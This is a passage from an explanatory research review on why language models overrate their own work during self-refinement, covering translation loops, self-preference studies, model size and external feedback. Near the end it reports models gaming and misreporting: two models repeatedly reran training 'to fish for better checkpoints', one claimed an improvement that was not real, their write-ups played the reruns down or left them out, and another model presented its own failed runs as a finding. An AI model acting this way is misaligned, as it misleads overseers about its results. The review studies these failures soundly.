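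The corresponding risk in translation would be a judge that rates fluency perfectly but can't assess accuracy. It would accept any revision that made the English smoother, even if the meaning became less accurate, and rating the text again would give the same result. The construction proves only that such a decline is possible, and the nearly flat human scores for Yoruba show little sign of one.

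Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the quick test for each round and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost answers. The equivalent for a text is an occasional check by someone who can assess what the regular judge misses.

### Tests that would separate the causes

Each cause should produce a different pattern of results when an experimenter changes one part of the loop. In the table, "lucky ratings" are fleeting rating errors that the acceptance rule selects, and "selected blind spots" are faults in the selected versions that the model overlooks every time. Each entry describes what should happen to the gap's growth if the listed cause were the only one.

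| Change to the experiment | Lucky ratings | Selected blind spots | False corrections | Shared history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the final versions again with the same prompt | Shrinks | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Rate the final versions again in a fresh context | Shrinks | Stays | Stays | Shrinks |
| Accept every revision | Disappears | Disappears | Stays | Stays |
| Choose among independent drafts instead of revising | Stays | Stays | Disappears | Disappears |
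| Give the reviser a list of errors from a different text | Stays | Stays | Shrinks | Stays |

A model may also be more lenient towards text in its own turn of a conversation. A fresh context removes this leniency along with any other effects of history, so that test can't separate them.

The translation loop still lacks its most informative and easiest test, which is to have GPT-4 rate its round 10 translations again with the same prompt. If the average fell back to around −7, lucky ratings would explain most of the gap's growth. If it stayed near 0, the translations would contain errors that GPT-4 consistently misses. GPT-4 would have to produce the new ratings with its usual randomness, because otherwise it would mostly repeat its first rating, lucky or not.

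## Is the model favouring itself or just grading badly?

The gap between a model's rating of its own work and the work's measured quality can come from favouritism, leniency towards every text, failure to notice errors, or a mix of these. Only favouritism counts as self-preference. If GPT-4 gave its round 10 translations near-perfect scores on a second reading, that would not show that it favours its own work, because it might overlook the same errors in anyone's translation.

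Two kinds of comparison can separate favouritism from bad grading. The first is to have the model also grade text of the same quality by someone else. If a model overrates its own translations by 8 points and another system's equally poor translations by 6, only 2 points can be favouritism. The second is to keep the text the same and change who appears to have written it. The ten-round experiments included neither, because each model graded only its own text.

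### Rewording another system's translations

Xu and colleagues ran one separate experiment with text the grading models had not written. Madlad400-10b, a multilingual translation system, translated 100 Yoruba sentences into English. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini then each reworded the translations in their own style, without being told to improve them. Each model graded the translations before and after its rewording, and the researchers measured quality with BLEURT.

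GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the original translations. After the rewording, bias rose in all three models. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a fall in quality that the models mistook for an improvement, and conclude that models favour text in their own style.

GPT-4 and Gemini underrated translations by another system, Madlad, but overrated their own first drafts by at least 8 points in the human check on Yoruba. This is some evidence that they favour their own work, but the two sets of translations may not have been equally good. If Madlad's were better, the models had less room to overrate them and more to underrate them.

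The rise after rewording has other possible explanations. BLEURT can give a harmless rewording a lower score, so part of the fall in quality may not be real. Language models may also rate the reworded English higher regardless of which model wrote it. Having GPT-4 grade Gemini's rewordings would have tested this second explanation. If GPT-4's bias rose almost as much for Gemini's rewordings as for its own, the cause would be a general preference for that kind of English rather than self-preference. Xu and colleagues left comparisons between models to future work.

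There is some evidence for such a general taste. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed data from Laurito and colleagues (2025), in which five models each described the same products, research papers and films. Each model then chose between each of these descriptions and one written by a person. If models favour their own writing, each should choose its own descriptions over the human-written ones more often than it chooses the other models'.

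On products, the models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin estimates that the study had a 97% chance of detecting a true advantage of 5 points. The models' shared preference for model-written text was far larger. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

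In these tests, models from 2023 and 2024 chose between short descriptions rather than grading translations. The results still show that a model can be biased towards machine-written text without favouring its own.

### The same patch in a different part of the conversation

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, used the other kind of comparison, which keeps the text the same. Models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that check whether a patch works. They then rated the patches for correctness on a ten-point scale under three conditions. In the first, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the second, it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply.

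Khullar and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Random ratings score 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| Where the patch appeared | AUROC | Pairs ranked the wrong way round |
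|---|---|---|
| User's message in a new conversation | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Model's own earlier turn | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| Same reply as the rating | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

The ratings of failing patches rose most. The scale's ceiling may explain part of this, since a patch already rated 9 can gain only one point. The gap between the ratings of bad and good patches still narrowed, and this uneven inflation can lead to wrong decisions when an acceptance rule relies on the ratings.

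The layout of the conversation can't be the whole cause of the inflation. When a model rated another model's patch that was presented as the rater's own earlier reply, the inflation was much smaller and often absent. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of GPT-5's patches still had an AUROC of 0.99. Inflation was strongest when the patch appeared in the model's own turn and the model had actually written it.

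Simply telling a model that it wrote the patch had little effect in a test by Khullar and colleagues, which used ratings of security risk, not correctness. Whether the prompt named the model as the author, named another model, or named no author, a given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. In another test on security risk, giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

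In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rate sets of 20 story elements picked from a list of 200. On a scale from 1 to 7, the models rated sets labelled "your own selection" 0.43 points higher than sets labelled "another language model". The effect was about the same whether the label was true or false.

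The two results conflict less than they seem to. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a 1-to-7 scale, and half a point is 5% of the range of a 0-to-10 scale. Chae and colleagues had enough ratings to show that a shift of this size was real, while Khullar and colleagues compared a similar shift with the much larger effect of placing a patch in the model's own turn.

Labelling a text as a model's own doesn't always raise the model's ratings of it. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall rating by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered the feasibility rating by 0.12. When labels name real models, those models' reputations may also affect the ratings. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) found that the label "Claude" raised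 the scores of blog posts and the label "Gemini" lowered them, whoever had written the posts. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that Claude rated texts higher on average when they carried a rival's label.

Attribution of this kind can't explain why the gap widened in the translation loop, where the judge saw no earlier turns. It could explain part of the gap in Pan and colleagues' essay loop, where the judge saw them. A coding agent that reviews its own patch in the same conversation where it wrote it comes closest to the conditions Khullar and colleagues tested.

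### Equally wrong answers by other models

A judge can also appear to favour itself only because a question is too hard for it. Suppose it must choose between its own wrong answer and another model's right one. If it can't tell which is right and guesses, it will pick its own half the time, and a simple measure will count all of those picks as self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues correct for this with an "evaluator quality baseline". For tasks with known answers, the baseline measures how the judge votes on the same question when the wrong answer comes from another model.

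1. Pick a question that the judge answered wrongly and a reference model answered correctly.
2. Show the judge both answers, once in each order, and average the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Find other models that also got this question wrong.
4. Put one of their answers in place of the judge's, and measure the probability that the judge votes for it over the same correct answer. If several models qualify, average the results.
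5. Subtract the probability in step 4 from the one in step 2.
6. Average the differences over all such questions and test whether the result is above zero.

The judge's ability and the question are the same in both comparisons. A judge that guesses will vote for a wrong answer half the time, whether the answer is its own or another model's, so the difference between the two rates is zero.

The table gives examples from MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. The percentages for other models' answers are calculated from the published differences.

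| Task and judge | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for others' wrong answers | Difference in points | Wrong answers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 | 144 |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7% | 40.3% | 9.4 | 29 |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 42.5% | 10.3 | 111 |
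| MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 | 58 |

On MATH500, the correction reduced measured self-preference by an average of 98.76% across 11 judges, but the reduction varied by judge. Seven were slightly more likely to vote for another model's wrong answer than for their own, which counts as a reduction of more than 100% and offsets smaller reductions elsewhere. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured itself by 20.0 points and Qwen2.5-32B by 12.4, both statistically significant.

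On MMLU, seven of the 11 judges still showed significant self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues call this surprising for a task with objective answers, and suggest that models may favour the style of argument they learned in training. Sample size may explain part of the contrast with MATH500. Qwen2.5-7B favoured itself by about the same amount on both tasks, but its result was significant only on MMLU, which had almost four times as many wrong answers to test. The average reduction on MMLU was also large, about 93%.

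One weakness of the method is that two wrong answers may not be equally convincing. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only other models' answers that made the same mistake as the judge's, and separately by using only models of similar overall accuracy. Both checks gave consistent but less precise results.

Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the self-preference measured across all their experiments to difficulty in judging. That figure doesn't carry over to self-bias in refinement, because their judges chose between two answers, while a refinement loop usually scores one text at a time.

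### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on a task closer to the grading in a refinement loop. A judge decided whether a single text met a single criterion. The criteria came from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas. Twelve models wrote responses and judged them all.

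Pombal and colleagues took the criteria that responses had failed and calculated how often each judge wrongly passed them. They then divided the judge's rate for its own responses by its rate for responses from unrelated models. The ratio is 1 if the judge is equally lenient with both, and 1.5 if it wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of the other models' failures.

Eleven of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most were close to 1 and only two were individually significant. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53. If each judge's ratio were equally likely to be above or below 1, at least 11 of the 12 would be above it only about 0.3% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence because the judges all graded the same responses, so their results are not independent.

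The ratios were often larger on LiveCodeBench, where each criterion was whether a program would pass a particular test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, though this is a ratio between small rates, since 97% of its verdicts were correct. Some of the difference could arise because a strong model's failures are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how hard they were to judge and compared them within each group, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups.

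Even this need not be favouritism. A model that misreads a problem while writing a program may misread it the same way while checking the program, and so pass its own mistake but perhaps catch a different one by another model. Similarly, GPT-4 could misread a Yoruba idiom both when it translates a sentence and when it grades the translation. The ratio would then be above 1 even though GPT-4 graded every text using the same wrong reading of the idiom.

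More reasoning did not solve the problem here either. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 with low reasoning effort, 1.48 with medium and 1.60 with high, and the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. Roytburg and colleagues had their judges reason step by step before voting, which reduced self-preference in some cases but seemed to increase it in Qwen models.

### Recognising its own text

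If a model favours its own text when the prompt doesn't identify the author, it must be responding to something in the text. It may recognise its own writing, but researchers disagree about whether models can. As *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models could distinguish their own text from other text to some extent, and that this ability correlated with self-preference. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent recognition. The models they tested picked the answer they rated best, regardless of who wrote it.

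*Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that the ten models it tested mostly failed to recognise their own writing. Their accuracy at identifying which of the ten had written a text was close to the 10% expected from guessing. Most also scored below 90% at classifying whether a text was their own, although always answering no would score 90%.

A model may still react differently to its own text even if it can't identify it as its own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain models were about the next word in a text. They were less uncertain when reading their own text than when reading another model's, even when all the models were playing the same character, such as a pirate.

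Pombal and colleagues asked nine of their judges whether they had written each response. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for responses that the judges correctly identified as their own and 0.72 for those they did not. Recognising their own work could therefore be making the judges more lenient. But the results of Davidson and colleagues suggest that a model could also be more likely to claim a program as its own because it mistakenly believes the program works.

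### Preferring predictable text

Another possibility is that models prefer predictable text. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and a model's own writing tends to have low perplexity. According to Żatuchin's review, Wataoka and colleagues found in 2024 that model judges gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, regardless of who wrote it. Such a preference would look like self-preference even if the model could not recognise its own work.

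Predictability doesn't explain everything Pombal and colleagues found. The ratio on LiveCodeBench was still 1.48 among the quarter of programs most predictable to each judge. The corresponding ratio on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, was only 1.03.

In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, every model chose story elements from the same list of sentences, so judges could not favour their own wording. The models still differed in which elements they tended to pick. In a first round without labels, Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average of 4.88 out of 7 and other models' selections 3.79, but most of the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points, excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. With those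 two included, the estimate was 0.18 points, though self-preference was not significant in a statistical model that let the effect vary between judges.

If favouritism were a separate process inside a model, removing it should leave the model's sound judgments intact. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Breaking the Mirror* by altering the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B while it compared summaries. Their best interventions reversed 97% of the model's unjustified choices of its own summary, but also between 47% and 93% of the choices in which its own summary was better. The interventions seem to have pushed the model away from its own summaries in general, without making it a better judge of them.

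### How much of the growth is self-preference?

Most of these experiments compare a model's own text with text from other sources, but in a refinement loop the model writes every version, including the first draft. So, like constant leniency, self-preference that adds the same amount to the score in every round raises self-bias but doesn't make it grow.

The bonus would contribute to the growth if it increased from round to round, perhaps because each rewrite made the text more predictable to the model. This is plausible, since Tan and colleagues found that refinement moves a text towards the kind of language the model prefers. Xu and colleagues measured fluency over the rounds but not perplexity, so their results can't show whether the text became more predictable.

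Żatuchin reports that Guey and Bougault (2026) tested for self-preference in revision, using a program to check whether revised texts followed their instructions. They found no self-preference in four families of models, but their test could have missed an effect smaller than 13 percentage points.

This evidence does not show that self-preference caused any of the growth in the translation loop. Selection among noisy ratings could produce nearly all of GPT-4's 6.5-point rise without favouritism. Self-preference may also have contributed, but nobody has measured its effect.

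The refinement studies lacked a control in which the same judge graded another writer's text at every round. Having GPT-4 and Gemini grade each other's final translations would not be enough. The acceptance rule in GPT-4's loop keeps versions with faults that GPT-4 misses, and Gemini might detect some of those faults. GPT-4 would then score its translations higher than Gemini did, even if it did not favour its own work. The ranking-based measure of self-bias has the same problem if it is applied to the final outputs of a loop.

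A better control would have another model write and revise the translations, starting from drafts about as good as GPT-4's, while GPT-4 still gave the feedback, rated the translations and decided which revisions to keep. If GPT-4's rating error grew by 6 points in this setup, compared with 6.5 when GPT-4 refines its own translations, self-preference could account for only about half a point. If it grew by 2 points, self-preference could account for up to 4.5, although some of that might still come from sentences that GPT-4 misunderstands both when translating and when judging.

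## Do larger models show less of it?

In the one direct test of size, the largest model showed the least self-bias. Xu and colleagues ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) through their translation loop on 100 Yoruba sentences. Self-bias was still growing in the later rounds for the 7B and 13B models, but it levelled off after round 5 for the 70B model. They conclude that larger models are more resilient to self-bias and can therefore assess their own output more accurately.

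Comparing models from one family is sensible because they differ less in training than, say, GPT-4 and Mixtral. But this comparison covers only one family, from 2023, and one language pair, and it measures quality with converted BLEURT scores. The flat stretch is also hard to distinguish from a slow rise. If the changes in rating error between rounds 5 and 10 have a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% confidence interval for their average is about ±1 point.

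The other early evidence comes from the essay loop, where Pan and colleagues found weaker inflation with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. They suggest that more capable models may be less prone to it, and leave the effect of scale to future work. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, and the two differ in much besides size. The scale's upper limit may also have made GPT-4's inflation look weaker. In its essay on happiness, the judge's average score reached 10 out of 10 at the third revision. It couldn't rise after that, so any later improvement that human raters noticed would narrow the gap between their scores and the judge's.

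### Better drafts or better judgment?

A larger model could show less self-bias because its drafts are better, which leaves less room to overrate them, or because it detects more errors when judging them. Size could also make a model favour its own text more or less.

Better drafts and better judgment are easy to confuse. In the earlier illustration, no revision removed a major error, and the model had a new chance to notice each one every time it read the draft. The illustration below is a variation on that one.

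| Model | Major errors | Chance of noticing each | Self-bias, round 0 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 4 | 40% | 12.0 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Better drafts, same judgment | 2 | 40% | 6.0 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Same drafts, better judgment | 4 | 70% | 6.0 | 11.9 | 13.5 |

Either improvement halves the initial self-bias. The model with better drafts then behaves as Llama 2 70B did. Its self-bias stays lower and is almost flat after round 5, because nearly every translation already has a perfect rating and no revision can score higher. The model with better judgment, however, is still becoming more biased at round 10.

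The levelling-off that Xu and colleagues read as resilience to self-bias could occur even if the larger model is no better a judge than the smaller ones. Llama 2 70B's self-ratings would show whether this happened. If it was giving nearly every translation a 0, the top score, when its self-bias stopped growing, its ratings could not rise any further. If its ratings had stopped well short of 0, it was still finding faults and rejecting revisions. The published comparison of the three sizes includes only bias and skewness, which can't distinguish these cases.

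There is better evidence that stronger models judge better on a first reading. In the human check on Yoruba, GPT-4 initially deducted 46% as many points from its translations as the human rater did, and GPT-3.5 deducted only 12% as many. By round 10, however, GPT-4's advantage had nearly disappeared, as it was deducting about 3% as many points as the human rater and GPT-3.5 almost none.

Swapping the judges would separate the two effects more cleanly. If Llama 2 70B graded the 7B model's drafts and the 7B model graded the 70B model's, draft quality and judging skill would no longer rise together.

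### When better drafts raise self-bias

Better drafts don't always lower self-bias. In the word-coverage task, GPT-4's first drafts were far more complete than GPT-3.5's, but GPT-4 overrated its work more in the early rounds. This is probably because a judge is more likely to mistakenly pass a draft missing one word than a draft missing ten.

In the earlier illustration of this task, with a judge that notices half of the omissions, self-bias was 0.13 when each word had an 88% chance of being included and 0.23 when the chance was 97%. To bring self-bias back down to 0.13, the judge would have to notice about 69% of the omissions instead of half.

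The effect reverses once the drafts are nearly perfect. If a model has a 99% chance of including each word and the judge notices half of the omissions, about 74% of texts are complete and self-bias falls to 0.12. On an all-or-nothing scale, self-bias can therefore rise and then fall as models improve, even if their judgment never changes. A larger model could show more or less self-bias than a smaller one, depending on how complete each model's drafts are.

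### Self-preference by size, measured once

Newer studies cover many more models, but they measure self-preference without refinement. *Beyond the Surface* compared Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 everyday requests and then chose between its own answers and those of Llama-3.1-70B. A panel of three other models judged the same pairs, and the study measured self-preference as how much more often the model picked its own answers than the panel picked them.

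The 0.5B model picked its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the panel did, compared with 2.1 points for the 14B model. All the models above 7B showed a much smaller excess than the smaller ones. The pattern was similar when Llama 3.1 8B and 70B each judged their own answers against the other's, with an excess of 21.6 points for the 8B model and 0.4 for the 70B model.

Much of this could be poor judgment rather than favouritism. Suppose the panel prefers a tiny model's answers 5% of the time. If the model can't tell good answers from bad and guesses, it picks its own half the time and appears to favour itself by 45 percentage points. If its answers were as good as its rival's, the same guessing would produce no apparent self-preference. As models grow, they guess less and their answers come closer in quality to those of Llama-3.1-70B. Both changes push the measured self-preference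 towards zero.

A test of writing style has the same problem. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in an attractive style, the excess fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the untuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. The models may have been responding to their own style. But DeepSeek-V3 is a strong model, so its rewriting may also have improved the weaker answers, and a smaller difference in quality reduces the effect of guessing.

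The same study tested whether reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are fairer. It compared three models built on Qwen2.5-32B, again with Llama-3.1-70B as the rival. The last column divides the excess by the largest possible excess.

| Model | Own answers preferred by the panel | Own answers preferred by the model | Excess in points | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
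| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (ordinary) | 60.2% | 62.8% | 2.6 | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 49.0% | 53.8% | 4.8 | 9% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 92.4% | 93.0% | 0.6 | 8% |

QwQ-32B overrated its own answers the least of the three, but the panel already preferred them 92.4% of the time, so there was little room to overrate them. As a share of the room each model had, the three results are almost the same. They are also imprecise. If a model and the panel disagree on a quarter of 500 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the excess is about ±4.4 points, which is wider than two of the three differences.

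### Twenty models on equally good answers

Comparing only equally good answers avoids most of the problem with guessing. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* did this for 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every model's answers to 100 requests on a scale of 0 to 10, and the paper treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

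Each model then judged its own answer against the equally good ones, once in each order. The study recorded a preference only if the model picked the same answer both times. It then took the rate at which the model picked its own answer and subtracted the rate at which it picked an arbitrarily chosen answer in pairs written by others. A positive result means the model favours itself.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed almost no preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat, which has 560 billion parameters, favoured its own answers most, by 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers most, by 22.9 points. The study found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference.

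Seven of the 20 models failed the study's test of judging skill, which required them to pick the clearly better of two answers at least 80% of the time. Among the 13 that passed, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8, and three fell in between. The table shows the results within three families.

| Model | Parameters | Clearly better answer picked | Self-preference in points |
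|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 51% | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 77% | −6.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 84% | −15.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 78% | 18.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27 billion | 81% | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 671 billion | 82% | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 82% | 22.6 |

Larger models judge better within the Llama and Gemma families, but self-preference doesn't change with size in the same way across families. Llama-3.2-3B looks perfectly fair only because it was guessing. The two DeepSeek models have the same number of parameters and judge equally well, yet their self-preference differs by 20 points, so something other than size must explain the difference.

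The results for reasoning models are harder to interpret. Qwen3-235B favoured itself by 9.0 points in its ordinary version and 12.4 in its reasoning version. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking favoured others, but they picked the clearly better answer only 55% and 51% of the time. Models this capable should not score so close to chance on easy pairs, and the prompt, which required a single-letter answer, may have caused the low scores.

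The study's baseline also removes less than intended. The comparison answer in each pair is chosen arbitrarily, so the baseline mainly reflects how often a judge is consistent when the order changes, and it can't capture a preference for a particular style. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will still appear to favour itself, even if it would prefer the same answer just as strongly when another model wrote it.

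With that reservation, the two studies are consistent. Self-preference falls steeply with model size when the answers differ in quality, but shows no clear trend when they are equally good. The most likely explanation is that size mostly improves models' judgment and drafts, and has no consistent effect on favouritism.

### When self-preference is deserved

A strong model should often prefer its own work, because its work is often better. Suppose one model solves 90% of a set of problems and another solves 60%, independently. On the problems that exactly one of them solves, a perfect judge would choose the stronger model's answer 86% of the time. If the stronger model is the judge, it could choose its own answers that often without any bias, even though the rate looks like heavy self-preference.

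*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates deserved from harmful self-preference by using tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, factual questions and code. Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, and much of the stronger models' self-preference was deserved. But when a stronger model got an answer wrong, it was more inclined than weaker models to prefer its own answer to a right one.

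Roytburg and colleagues' MMLU results show the same trade-off. Multiplying each model's rate of voting for its own wrong answers by the number of wrong answers tested gives about 39 such votes for Llama-3.2-3B and 38 for Llama-3.3-70B. The totals are close because the larger model made far fewer mistakes but voted for them at a much higher rate.

The rate matters more than the total for refinement, because refinement can only help with drafts that are wrong or incomplete, and a strong model judges its own work least reliably on those drafts. A model can therefore have a low average self-bias and still rarely fix its mistakes. But these judges chose between two answers, and a model that prefers its own answer to another model's might still find fault with it when reading it alone.

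### The models of 2026

Current models are far more capable than Llama 2, but they still overrate their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the normal work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and models preferred their own output to better human work.

That finding concerns ranking, not a self-rating that grows over rounds. It could reflect self-preference, or the general preference for model-written text that Żatuchin found in older models. A study of job applications reports both preferences. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models preferred résumés they had written over those by people or other models, even after the researchers controlled for quality. The bias against human-written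 résumés ranged from 68% to 88% across major models.

Better drafts still leave room for inflated ratings, at least on open-ended work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the best models in an earlier round of the same project, met 65% of the criteria on average. A model that judged its own work to meet every criterion would have overrated it by 35 percentage points.

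Some of the remaining mistakes are hard for their author to notice. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who shared this misunderstanding would have passed the write-up.

None of these newer studies tracks both a model's self-ratings and an outside measure of quality from round to round, as the Llama 2 comparison did. The patent experiment by Koike-Akino and colleagues comes closer, since GPT-5.6 Sol revised its drafts over several rounds. When the model received the judge's report, the judge's scores rose by 1.28 points on the fastest setting and by 0.92 with much more reasoning. But the drafts written with more reasoning also started with higher scores, and without an attorney's score for each round, the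 smaller rise doesn't show that reasoning reduced the inflation.

Even a model with better judgment may overrate its own work. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way of training models. When progress stalled, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Fable 5 claimed an improvement, but its method produced no real one.

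This is the same selection among noisy results that can inflate self-ratings in the translation loop, but here the transcripts show that both models recognised that repeated runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

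## Does outside feedback stop it?

Outside feedback can narrow the gap between a model's ratings and the quality of its work, either by improving the work or by replacing the model's ratings as the basis for choosing which version to keep. How well it does either depends mostly on how much information it contains. A grader with the correct answer can provide the most information, program tests provide some, and a second model without the answer may add little.

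### A grader with the reference translation

Xu and colleagues replaced the self-feedback in their Yoruba translation loop with feedback from InstructScore, a model that marks errors in a translation by comparing it with a reference. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini each revised their translations over five rounds. The feedback gave the location, type and severity of each error, in the same format as the self-feedback, but did not include the reference or a suggested correction.

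With this feedback, the BLEURT scores of all three models' translations rose consistently. On the mouse sentence, GPT-4 began with the same draft as before.

| Version | Core of the wording | Human score | InstructScore's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −10 |
| First revision | "four mice without diabetes that were diabetic" | −2 | −6 |
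| Second revision | "4-month-old mice that are non-diabetic that were diabetic" | −1 | −1 |

The first revision corrected "rats" to "mice" and said that the animals had recovered from diabetes, not developed it. The second corrected their age. When GPT-4 relied on its own feedback, all three mistakes remained after two revisions, and the human score was still −11.

GPT-4 could therefore repair this sentence once InstructScore's feedback showed where the errors were. But Xu and colleagues call InstructScore an oracle because it had access to the reference translation. The test shows what GPT-4 can do with accurate criticism. Someone who already has a good translation has little use for another, so translators couldn't adopt this as a remedy.

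The feedback may also have steered GPT-4 towards the reference's wording. The second revision begins with the same nine words as the reference, including "We now have", which replaced "At this point" though that was not a serious mistake. This may explain some of the rise in BLEURT scores, because BLEURT compares the output with the same reference. The corrections to the mouse sentence are improvements regardless of the reference.

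Xu and colleagues report that external feedback greatly reduced bias, but they measured the bias of the external grader, InstructScore, as its rating minus measured quality. InstructScore was too harsh on poor translations and became more accurate as the translations improved. The experiment replaced GPT-4's feedback with a better grader's but didn't test whether GPT-4 had become a better judge of its own work. GPT-4 might still have given every version a perfect score. If it had, its self-bias on the last version would have been only 1 point, compared with 11 when it used its own feedback, because the translation was better.

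### Telling a model which criteria it missed

*RefineBench* tests informed feedback on a much wider range of work. Its 1,000 problems come from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each has a checklist of about ten yes/no criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. *RefineBench* gave 34 models up to five turns per problem. In one condition the models got no feedback, and in the other they were told after each turn which criteria their answer had failed.

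| Model | First answers that passed | Fifth turn, no feedback | Fifth turn, told which criteria failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points with feedback and 2.1 without it. Models given only half of the criteria fixed most of the problems they had been told about but still struggled with the rest.

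The differences between models are harder to interpret. GPT-5 gave better first answers than Claude Opus 4.1 but finished well below it. However, each model revised its own draft from its own list of failures. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) points out that such comparisons don't show whether the differences would persist if every model had the same draft and feedback.

Two models also repeated the test in a third condition, in which they received the full list of criteria but weren't told which ones they had met. This helps to show what the feedback contributes.

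| What the model knew | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fifth turn | Llama-3.1-70B, fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 31.3% | 4.6% |
| All the criteria | 75.8% | 48.2% |
| Which criteria its last answer had failed | 94.7% | 69.7% |

Most of the gain came from knowing what a good answer should contain. Adding the verdicts raised Gemini's score by another 18.9 points and Llama's by 21.5. A model that could judge its own answers accurately would gain little from the verdicts once it had the criteria, so these increases roughly measure how much the models lost by misjudging their own work. The measure is rough because a short list of failures also focuses a model's attention in a way that a full checklist does not.

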